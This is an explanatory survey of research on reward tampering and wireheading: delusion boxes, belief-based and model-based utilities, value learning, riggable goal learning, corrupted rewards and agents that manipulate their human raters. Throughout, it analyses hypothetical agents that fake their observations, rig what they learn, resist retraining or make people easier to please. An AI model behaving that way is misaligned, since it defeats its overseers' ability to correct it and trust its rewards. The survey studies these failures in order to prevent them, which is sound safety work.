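Scoring the future with the current reward module doesn't remove the path, because the current module would give the same high score to the same false observation. A path in such a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive can be real with a grid in which the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the module counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

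The agent has some reason to keep its view clear, because it uses its observations to choose later actions. But if the reward module has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposed a different input to the utility function in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He starts with the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his mental model of the world, which he built from observations, and not on anything he currently sees.

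An agent of this kind computes its utility in four steps:

1. During a training period, it explores and collects a history h of actions and observations.
2. It looks for the program q that best explains the history, weighing how well the program fits against how long it is.
3. It matches a description written by the designer, such as "John Smith is healthy", to a variable inside that program.
4. To score a history, it works out how probable each sequence of hidden states is according to the program, and averages the utility over those sequences.

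In symbols, with z for a sequence of hidden states, the second and fourth steps are:

```
q0    =  the program q with the highest  P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)
u(h)  =  Σ_z  P(z | h, q0) · u_q0(h, z)
```

The average runs over hidden states within a single model, not over models. An agent that gives one model a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent uses only the more probable one, so a small amount of new evidence can change its utilities abruptly. There is also no known algorithm for finding the best program, so in practice the agent would have to settle for a good one from a limited class.

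The method requires some advance knowledge of the environment. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write the model and the utility function together, while one who knows nothing about it can't describe anything for the agent to look for. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes, since designers know that it contains people, buildings and crops even if they can't program a complete model of it. He argues that other designs need advance knowledge too, such as knowing that the environment will send the agent accurate rewards, which is already a lot to know about it.

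### Two worked examples with a delusion box

Hibbard's main example has an environment with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step:

- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.
- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 1 per cent, it takes the opposite value instead.

The agent observes s and v but not r. It can switch on a delusion box, which makes it see whatever values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when its guess equals r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

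The agent first has to learn that there is a world behind its observations. With the box off, the two observed values usually run through a cycle of seven steps. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped. The cycle must therefore depend on something other than the observations, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few for seven steps. Hibbard used a short program to test 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values, and only the rules above reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent will very probably learn these rules, though an unlucky run of coincidences could mislead it. The designer's description then picks out r in the learned model.

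An agent that keeps the box off always knows r, because r is the value of s that it saw one step earlier. It gets utility 1 at every step. With the box on, it extrapolates from the last real values it saw and misses every random flip. After seven steps without real observations, its next guess is right with probability 0.96. This falls to 0.72 after 70 steps and to 0.5 in the long run. False observations can't improve the guess, so the agent leaves the box off.

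In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that observes it is right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. With the box permanently on, the average is 0.5.

In both examples, the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe anything. Its utility function then gives it no reason to prefer real observations, so it would be indifferent to the box. He acknowledges that his examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

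The result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's argument that most agents will delude themselves, because Ring and Orseau's agents score only observations. Hibbard's utility function also takes actions into account, and the agent learns from its actions which observations come from the world and which come from the delusion box.

### Why a false observation doesn't raise a belief

The 2021 paper generalizes Hibbard's proposal under the name belief-based rewards. The reward module takes as input the agent's belief state B_t, a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict what comes next. B_t may be a list of probabilities for the hidden states or the internal state of a neural network. The agent then uses observations only to keep its beliefs accurate.

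The diagram still contains a path from the action through the observation to the belief and the reward. The incentive disappears because the agent takes its own action into account when it updates its belief. An agent that has just taped a photograph over the lens, for example, doesn't treat the photograph as evidence about the workbench.

For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, this follows from an identity of probability theory. For any statement X about the world, and any action a:

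```
Σ_e  ρ(e | h a) · P(X | h a e)  =  P(X | h a)
```

The left side is the agent's average belief in X after the next percept. The right side is its belief in X once it has decided on the action but before it sees the result. So an action can raise the agent's expected belief that it has completed a task only by making completion more probable.

Suppose the reward is the probability the agent assigns to having just completed a task. Taping the photograph over the lens and idling is now worth 0, because the agent knows that it is idling. Taping it over the lens and continuing to work is worth 6, the same as working with the lens uncovered. The agent no longer gains from covering the lens, but it has no reason to avoid doing so unless seeing the workbench helps it work, as in Hibbard's examples.

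The identity protects the agent only if the reward is proportional to the probability. Suppose the module instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent considers it more likely than not that it has just completed a task. An agent that watches its work finds that it has failed on four steps out of ten, so its future is worth 6. An agent that works with the lens covered assigns a probability of 0.6 to having completed a task on every step. It is therefore rewarded every time, and its future is worth 10. The agent gains by not looking, even though all its beliefs are correct.

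### When the agent can change its own beliefs

Like the cleaning robot that overwrites its stored belief, an agent may try to raise a belief-based reward by altering the belief itself. Whether it gains depends on which model produces the beliefs that count. The work example gives these values:

| Utility depends on | Honest work | Cover the lens and idle | Overwrite the belief and idle |
|---|---|---|---|
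| The observation | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| The belief stored in memory at each later step | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| The belief that the present model would form | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The remedy in the last row is the same as for the reward module. The agent scores the future with its current predictive model, so a plan doesn't score higher by changing that model.

A later model can still affect what the agent does. In an example from the 2021 paper, one model encodes 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward module uses the first number as the probability of success, switching models reverses what the agent will work towards, although nothing in the world has changed. Ordinary further training could cause such a switch without any tampering.

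Everitt and colleagues again distinguish agents by how they plan for this. A TI-aware agent, which the 2021 paper calls TI-considering, plans around its own later changes, so it may have a reason to preserve its predictive model. It might resist even a more accurate model, because its future self would misread the new beliefs, though it could accept the new model if it also changed the reward module to match. A TI-unaware agent, which the paper calls TI-ignoring, plans as if it will always use its present model, so it has no incentive to influence later models. It won't resist retraining or protect its model from damage.

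These results assume that the reward module stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if, for example, people could read the agent's beliefs and reacted to them. The 2021 paper also combines belief-based rewards with scoring by the current reward module. Under similar assumptions, an agent designed this way has no incentive to tamper with either the module or its input.

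An agent can also have false beliefs without having altered anything. Hibbard accepts in a 2013 note that his method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

The reply is right about how much an agent depends on its model, but the two kinds of error have different effects. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer gets a bad outcome by its own utility function, while one that mistakes a photograph for a finished job computes a high utility. A learning method that rewards whatever leads to high computed utility may reinforce the second mistake.

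### Finding the right variable in the model

An agent can have a perfect model and still not know which of the model's variables the designer cares about. In Hibbard's example with the directly observed variable, the designer's description is "the environment variable that is observed". The agent's model contains both that variable, s, and the observation of it, o. If the matching step picks o by mistake, the agent can switch on the box, set the next observation equal to its last guess, and get utility 1 at every step. This is more than the 0.875 it gets by watching s, so the wrong match brings back the incentive to self-delude even though the model is as accurate as before.

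Hibbard leaves the details of matching to other research. He suggests that a description could include text, images and sounds, and points to active work on recognising people and objects. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a match appears. He also expects a real agent to keep improving its model after training, which may change the match. The agent could therefore pick the wrong variable each time its model is updated.

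His confidence seems more justified for objects with a distinctive appearance than for goals such as health or happiness. A recogniser that works on pictures of John Smith has to identify him in a program's internal variables, which may not resemble a picture of him. An agent that searches hard for high utility may also look for situations in which the recogniser is wrong.

The 2021 paper concludes, more narrowly, that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward module can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. Otherwise, the agent may seek out belief states that the module misinterprets. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to change its model, so the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable. Everitt and colleagues infer that these beliefs are interpretable, at least in principle. They leave it to experiments to determine whether a module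 that reads beliefs is easier to design or train than one that reads the history.

A model that learns only to predict observations need not represent a fact that will never affect any observation. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later. What it sees after clearing the view depends on where the real diamonds are, so a good predictor has to represent their locations. If the agent could never remove the fakes, the predictor could discard those locations without losing accuracy.

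### Utility over environment programs

A designer can also leave out the belief state and define utility directly over the world. In AIXI, each hypothesis about the world is a program q that takes the agent's actions and outputs percepts. A program and a sequence of actions together fix everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. A small change to AIXI's formula makes use of this. Both sums below run over the programs that agree with the history so far, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits:

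```
AIXI:         Σ_q  2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …)
the variant:  Σ_q  2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a_1 a_2 a_3 …)
```

AIXI adds up the rewards that each program would output. The variant instead uses a utility function U to score the whole course of events inside each program. If the agent tapes a photograph over its camera lens and idles, the programs that describe the situation correctly contain a covered camera and an unfinished task, so U gives them a low score. The variant averages over all the programs that fit the history, whereas Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable one.

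The agent can't corrupt its beliefs in this model, because AIXI computes the weights of its hypotheses outside the environment. The formula doesn't guarantee this for a physical agent, whose beliefs are in a computer it can reach. Such an agent would also need to score every plan by its present beliefs, as in the last row of the table.

Identifying the relevant variables is harder here than in Hibbard's proposal, because U has to detect a completed task inside any program. One program might track every atom in the room, while another might use a compact description without atoms. No label marks the task in either. If the designer made U detect the completed task in the program's output instead, U would again be a utility function over observations.

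The agent may also be unable to tell from the evidence which program is right. Suppose two programs give the same percepts whatever the agent does, but the task is real in one and a perfect imitation in the other. No observation can change their relative weights, so if the program with the imitation is ten bits shorter, it will always have 1,024 times the weight of the other. How much the agent values its work then depends on how long the two programs happen to be.

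### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that an agent can fail to learn which action to prefer when its reward depends on differences it can't observe. Suppose a world has two states that produce the same observation, but only one carries a reward. The agent has two actions and doesn't know which one leads to the rewarded state. It will never find out, even though it can try each action as often as it likes and can't make an irreversible mistake.

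Kosoy assigns rewards only to differences that some experiment could in principle detect, but the agent itself doesn't have to see them. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. Alice will probably never see the result, but somebody could check it.

To do this, she replaces the labelled states of a model with instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies, for every course of action the agent might take from now on, how probable each sequence of observations would be. Two labelled states that no experiment can tell apart are the same instrumental state. The reward has to be a continuous function of the instrumental state. It also has to preserve mixtures. For example, a state that behaves like an even chance of two others must get the average of their rewards.

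Her main theorem is that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every experiment with a bounded numerical result defines such a reward function.

Observing something may destroy it. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. It can use levers on the outside to shape scrap metal into paperclips, but mice inside the box keep disturbing the work. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also causes the machinery to ruin it. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work, but keep it closed most of the time, so it never sees most of the paperclips it values.

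This partly solves the problem of finding the right variable, because a designer can specify an experiment instead of pointing to something in the agent's model. In Kosoy's example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The designer only has to define weight by a procedure for weighing the balls, and the definition still applies if the robot's model of the world changes completely.

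The approach also handles some kinds of input tampering. If the agent covers the lens with a photograph that it could later remove, an experiment that begins by removing the photograph will show the unfinished task, so the reward stays low. But if the agent builds a perfect delusion box, an illusion that no later action can expose, the result is by Kosoy's definition the same instrumental state as real success and has the same reward. The agent therefore still has reason to build one if it can do so without giving up too much reward.

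The agent's memory could distinguish the two cases, since its history records that it built the illusion. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the history and the instrumental state. The agent can still estimate these by experiment if it remembers the whole history. But she points out that every policy is optimal for some reward of this wider kind, so the wider definition does little to explain what it means to pursue a goal in the world.

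A similar difficulty arises when the agent is destroyed. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after its destruction, all the futures in which it no longer exists are one instrumental state with one reward, so it can't prefer those in which the person survives. A utility function over programs can assign these futures different values, because a program continues to describe the world after the robot is gone.

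Kosoy could allow different rewards for these futures, but the agent could not then learn those rewards, as in the world with two indistinguishable states. She suggests that an adviser who knows the value of such outcomes might guide the agent. She thinks it plausible that this arrangement has a provable learning guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

She also leaves open how to turn a goal that a designer stated in terms of one model into a reward function over instrumental states. One possibility she mentions is to choose the simplest reward function that agrees with the goal wherever the original model applies. The agent's rewards in unfamiliar situations would then depend on what counts as simple, and might not be the ones the designer would have chosen.

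## Using rewards as evidence about the right utility function

A value learning agent uses the reward module's output as evidence rather than as a goal. The output helps it infer which of several candidate utility functions is u*, the one its designer has in mind.

### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed this design as a replacement for reward maximisers. He objected that reward can't give an agent any goal except getting reward, so the designer's goal matters to the agent only as a means to reward. Even if the designer arranges the environment so that the agent gets reward only when her goal is met, a capable agent may change that arrangement.

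With h for a complete history up to the agent's horizon, and ρ(h) for the probability of that history under the plan, Dewey's value learner scores a plan with this formula:

```
Σ_h  ρ(h) · Σ_U  P(U | h) · U(h)
```

P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in h. The designer has to supply the candidate utility functions and the rule for calculating P. This rule determines what counts as evidence.

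Because h includes percepts that the value learner has not yet received, it scores each possible future using the beliefs about U that it would have at the end of that future. This gives it a reason to look for evidence about U, and may also give it a reason to arrange for the evidence to favour a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

According to the forum post *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey answers that the agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a utility function if the distribution over utility functions is well-behaved. The post argues that this helps only if people understand and trust the overall formula. If a designer instead gives the agent a starting utility function and some rules for updating it, the agent's goals may develop in surprising ways, including towards something like wireheading.

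### True reward, delusion and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, work out the case in which the evidence is an ordinary reward signal. They want an agent that a supervisor can control just by giving rewards, but that has no incentive to wirehead. In their model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward:

1. The action a leads to a state s.
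2. A principal (a person or program with the utility function u*) observes the state and gives the true reward u*(s).
3. A delusion function d_s, which is part of the state, turns the true reward into the observed reward r = d_s(u*(s)).

The agent sees only r. If the sensor works properly, d_s returns the true reward unchanged, but if the agent has jammed the sensor to always report 1, d_s returns 1 whatever the principal thinks.

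The agent has two sets of beliefs. One is the distribution B, which it uses to predict events. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. B can take tampering into account, so if the sensor in state s is jammed at reward 1, B(1 | s) is close to 1.

The distribution C is about the right utility function. It gives each candidate u a prior probability C(u). Since an undistorted reward equals u(s), C also implies a prediction of the reward, which ignores tampering:

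```
C(r | s)  =  the total prior probability of the candidates with u(s) = r
```

When the agent observes r in state s, it discards every candidate that gives s a utility other than r and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It therefore treats the reward as if it came straight from the principal. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C predict the same rewards in any state without delusion. The two predictions usually differ in a state with delusion.

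### The unconstrained agent is a reward maximiser

A natural design scores each action by the utility of the resulting state, using the beliefs about u that the agent will have after seeing the reward:

```
V(a) = Σ_s  B(s | a) · Σ_r  B(r | s) · Σ_u  C(u | s, r) · u(s)
```

Reward enters this formula only as evidence. Even so, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. After the agent observes r in state s, only candidates with u(s) = r remain, so the average utility of s is r. Replacing the innermost sum with r leaves the expected reward.

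For example, suppose the agent can choose between an honest state, where the sensor works, and a deluded state, where it always reports 1. There are two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Prior probability | Utility of the honest state | Utility of the deluded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| U_B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the honest state, the agent expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. That reward would show that U_A is right and the state is worth 1. Otherwise it would get 0 and learn that U_B is right and the state is worth 0. The honest state therefore has a value of 0.9.

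In the deluded state, the reward is certain to be 1. Only U_B gives this state a utility of 1, so the agent would become certain that U_B is right and value the state at 1. It therefore chooses delusion, even though it initially gives U_B only a one in ten chance of being right.

### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. An action is consistency-preserving if B and C predict the same rewards in every state it might lead to:

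```
B(r | s) = C(r | s)   for every reward r and every s with B(s | a) > 0
```

In the example, B and C both give a reward of 1 a probability of 0.9 in the honest state, so the constraint allows the agent to go there. In the deluded state, B gives that reward a probability of 1 but C gives it only 0.1, so the constraint excludes that state and the agent chooses the honest one.

The agent only has to compare two probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as wireheading. She also doesn't need to find out from the agent's internal representation whether its sensor is intact, which would be hard if that representation is a neural network.

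Theorem 14 of the paper states that for an agent restricted to these actions, the value function reduces to

```
V(a) = Σ_s  B(s | a) · Σ_u  C(u) · u(s)
```

The proof replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the original formula. By the rules of probability, averaging the posterior C(u | s, r) over the rewards that C predicts gives the prior C(u). The formula then no longer depends on the reward, so the agent scores states by its prior beliefs about u*.

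The theorem keeps the agent's average later belief equal to its present belief, but the agent can still learn from the reward once it arrives. This condition is adapted from what Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

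The agent still treats the rewards it observes as accurate, so it learns correctly only if they are undistorted. Everitt and Hutter assume that only the agent's deliberate actions distort rewards. Since the theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to take such actions, they conclude that the observed reward will match the true one.

### The chess example and the experiment

In a chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns prior 2/3 to the correct utility function, which values losing at −1, and prior 1/3 to another that values losing at 1. Both value the neutral position at 0. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. This convinces it that losing was the goal, so it values the plan at 1. The formula in Theorem 14 gives losing a value of −1/3 and the neutral position a value of 0, so the constrained agent doesn't try to lose.

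The constraint doesn't exclude all tampering. Everitt and Hutter say that it permits a delusion that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their definition, both are allowed in the neutral position, where the true reward is 0 anyway. After a loss, the swap would be allowed only if the two candidates were equally likely. The stated priors rule it out, because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 2/3 and C gives it 1/3. With equal priors, the constraint would let the agent swap the signal and learn the opposite of the truth, though the agent would have no incentive to do so.

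Everitt and Hutter also ran a small experiment with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four delusion functions:

- no delusion
- reversing the sign of the reward
- always reporting −3
- always reporting 3

Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go directly to any state.

The reward maximiser always chose a state that reported 3. The constrained agent worked out C accurately from B and chose only among permitted actions, all of which led to states without delusion under most parameter settings. Sign reversal usually failed the test because the prior was not symmetrical. The experiment confirms that the method works when the agent knows exactly how its sensors behave and the candidate list is short. It doesn't show how to get such knowledge in a realistic environment.

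### Where a consistent C comes from

The constraint relies on B and C matching for undeluded states. If a designer guessed C(U_A) = 0.8 in the example, B and C would differ for the honest state, and the constraint would forbid that state too.

Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B. The designer finds a few states where she is sure the sensor works, such as situations she has set up herself. In each of these states, B's probability for a reward must equal the total prior of the candidates that assign the state a utility equal to that reward. These equalities are linear equations in the unknown priors. In the example, one such state is enough, because B's probability of 0.9 for a reward of 1 must be the prior of U_A.

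The number of states needed is at least the number of candidates divided by the number of possible rewards. With ten candidates and seven rewards, at least two states are needed, and two well-chosen ones were enough in the experiment. Everitt and Hutter leave open what to do when the list of candidates is infinite or when no choice of C fits B exactly.

A designer could also start from C and construct B, but she would then need to specify how the sensor distorts the true reward in every state. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with this information could maximise the expected true reward directly, which would probably solve the wireheading problem without the constraint. They fear that specifying the distortion would usually be too hard.

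Everitt and Hutter also consider how much small errors matter. In the example, a designer could allow B and C to differ by up to 0.05. A delusion could then report 1 in the deluded state with a probability of at most 0.15, so that state's value would be at most 0.15, still far below 0.9. Small errors therefore don't necessarily make the approach fail, but they have no general result about such errors.

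The candidate utility functions can cause trouble if one of them defines utility as whatever reward the sensor reports. No reward can count against that candidate, because it fits the observed reward with or without tampering. An agent that gave it enough weight would want to tamper to raise the reported reward, rather than to shift the evidence.

To avoid this, the designer can restrict the candidates to functions of the part of the state that excludes the sensor. If she can't separate the sensor from the rest of the state, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest candidates that apply the same function to many small pieces of the agent's representation of the world and add up the results. Tampering with the sensor would change only a few pieces and so have little effect on the total. This assumes that the representation is laid out like the world and that the principal cares about all parts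 of the world roughly equally.

### What happens after the first step

If the agent takes only one step, it learns from its reward too late to affect its actions. The design is useful in practice only if the agent acts repeatedly, and Everitt and Hutter leave that case to future work.

An obvious extension is for the agent to score the future at each step with its current beliefs, so that u_t(s) = Σ_u C_t(u) · u(s). The agent then pursues a different utility function whenever its beliefs change. Suppose it is about to do one task, of kind X or kind Y, and it thinks X is the right kind with probability 0.6. The task is worth 1 if it is the right kind and 0 otherwise. The agent can first ask its designer which kind is right, without losing any utility.

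| How the agent scores the future | Do X without asking | Ask, then do the right task |
|---|---|---|
| With its present beliefs about u* | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| With the beliefs it will have after asking | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent currently believes that asking leads to task X with probability 0.6 and task Y with probability 0.4. It values X at 0.6 and Y at 0.4, so asking is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 it expects from doing X directly. The agent therefore declines free information about its own goal. A realistic agent of this kind might even remove its ability to learn.

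Scoring with later beliefs solves this problem. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that standard decision theory deals with uncertainty about facts but assumes fixed values. They extend it to agents that refine their values, and find that such agents can do better than agents that don't. As the example shows, whether an agent recognises this benefit in advance depends on which beliefs it uses to score the future. But scoring with later beliefs brings back the agent's incentive to choose what it will learn.

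### Rigging the learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal while they pursue it. They call the candidate goals reward functions, but each one scores a complete history, so it plays the role of a utility function. The learning process is a rule that gives each candidate R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. The agent maximises the expected score that the function it ends up with gives to its history.

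They define two properties of a learning process:

- It is unriggable if the average function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.
- It is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment that the agent can't change.

In symbols, with μ for a possible environment, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

```
P(R | h) = Σ_μ  P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)
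```

The agent's actions affect what it learns about μ, but not which R belongs to each μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because the average of an agent's possible later beliefs equals its present belief.

The main example is a child who chooses which parent to ask about a career and accepts whatever that parent says. Success as a banker is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the goal, because banking is easier to do well in. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child believes about the parents.

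If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The child learns an answer that was already settled, whichever parent she asks.

If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can pick her own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking her mother also costs 1, whatever the goal turns out to be. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she expects after asking her father. But asking her mother is worse for both goals, since it gives 9 instead of 10 for banking and 0 instead of 1 for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the candidates.

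If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child expects an even chance of each answer whichever parent she asks. But if her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", there is no fact about the right career for her to discover, because the answer depends on which parent she asks.

Armstrong and colleagues use another example to show that an unriggable process can still be harmful. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal without changing which side it will play. Whether or not it does, the goal that white should win has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing is much easier than winning. The definition of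 unriggability depends on the probability of each goal, not on whether the goal matches the side the agent plays.

They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, one can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average function after every history, so both lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the example with independent parents, the construction uses an even mixture of the two goals when the parents disagree. When both say "banker", it uses 3/2 of the banking function minus 1/2 of the medical one. If the child asks one parent and hears "banker", the other parent is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the two mixtures average out to the banking function. The "fact" being learned may therefore be a strange combination of goals that no designer had in mind.

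### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues give a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write its own function and put that in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the function someone would have put there had the agent never been switched on, this doesn't help the agent, because nothing it writes changes what that function would have been.

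They tested this in a 4 × 3 grid. The agent starts next to the money (worth 10 to a banker) and the stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Its father is one square away and its mother two. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives each goal a weight of 1/2. The counterfactual agent's goal is what its mother would have said if it had walked straight to her, which is the correct goal in this experiment.

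| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

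These are the values of the policies that the agents learned with Q-learning, averaged over 1,000 runs. In the first row, the standard agent walks to its mother and asks her, even though it already knows her answer, because its goal changes only when it asks. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money, which still counts for half. In the third, it asks its father because he is closer. The standard agent does as well as the counterfactual agent only in the last row, where the process is uninfluenceable.

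The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because both agents are judged by its definition of the goal. A real designer would have to define "asking" and "mother" in terms the agent can use. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. The designer would therefore have to get much of the process right in advance, even though people often choose a learning agent because they want to correct the process later.

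### When the evidence itself is wrong

An agent that doesn't want to falsify its rewards may still receive false ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this with a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. The paper measures an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor.

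If rewards can be corrupted in any way, the agent can't learn which states are good. For every environment, there is another in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent behaves the same way in both, so any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. In the robot example, the robot has no more reason to distrust the shower reward than the reward for baking cakes.

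Everitt and colleagues then assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high true reward. Even under these assumptions, the agent can choose badly. Suppose there are ten states, at most two of which are corrupt, with rewards from 0.1 to 1. Once the agent has visited every state, it stays in the one that seems best. In the worst case, that state has a true reward of 0.1 while another has 1, so the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. This holds for a reward maximiser and, under almost any prior, for an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Using rewards as evidence can remove the motive for tampering, but the agent also needs a way to tell which evidence is false.

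### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower, every observation of the shower's reward comes from the failed sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask a person from the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

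Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback that the agent receives there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can get feedback about it in a state known to be safe.
- The agent can get feedback about it in more than 2q different states.

Under the second condition, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q of the reports are false and all the others agree. If one room may be corrupt, reports from three rooms are enough. The agent that uses rewards as evidence then has an average regret per step that approaches zero.

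How well a source of feedback meets these conditions depends on where it is available. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many places. A supervisor can judge recorded situations in a laboratory where the equipment is known to work. Everitt and colleagues think both sources could realistically satisfy the theorem's conditions.

They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goals from what the person does. These actions mostly give information about states that can soon be reached from the current one. In their example, an agent in one of two states always sees the person choose the action that favours staying there. Either the person prefers that state, or the agent misperceives the action, and both explanations fit the evidence. If the agent is misperceiving the action but considers that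 less likely, it stays in the wrong state forever.

The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is, but not a mistake that the supervisor makes everywhere. It also assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states, so it doesn't apply if the agent can falsify its feedback wherever it goes.

When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest a quantilising agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor. It picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. Under their simplifying assumptions, if at most 2 states in 2,000 are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The two agents above can have a regret of almost 1 under the same conditions. Random choice helps because false rewards do the most harm when an agent always seeks the highest reward it observes.

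### When people are the reward module

The methods for finding a true reward assume that the principal's answer stays the same. But if the rewards come from people, the agent may be able to change what they want. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considers an agent that uses its model of the world to simulate how people would rate a history. The agent calculates how well its past actions turned out, learns to predict such results, and picks the action with the best predicted result, rather than looking ahead step by step.

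The designer has to decide whose ratings count. If people as they were just before each action rate that action, the agent can follow human values as they develop. But it also learns that making people easier to please leads to higher ratings later. If people as they were on one fixed date rate all actions, the agent doesn't connect its actions with changes in people's values. However, the designer would want to move that date forward occasionally, while the agent's calculation assumes it stays fixed. The agent may therefore modify itself to stop the date from moving, much as an agent that scores the future with its present beliefs may decline to learn.

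Hibbard chooses ratings from just before each action and adds a penalty. He compares how people rate the same events before the action and at each later step:

```
difference at step n = (rating by people at step n) − (rating by people just before the action)
```

A positive difference means that people have become easier to please. If the differences fail a chosen test, the action gets a value of 0. He offers three tests:

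1. No difference may be positive.
2. The differences may not add up to more than 0.
3. The differences may not add up to more than 0 when later ones count for more, in proportion to the time since the action.

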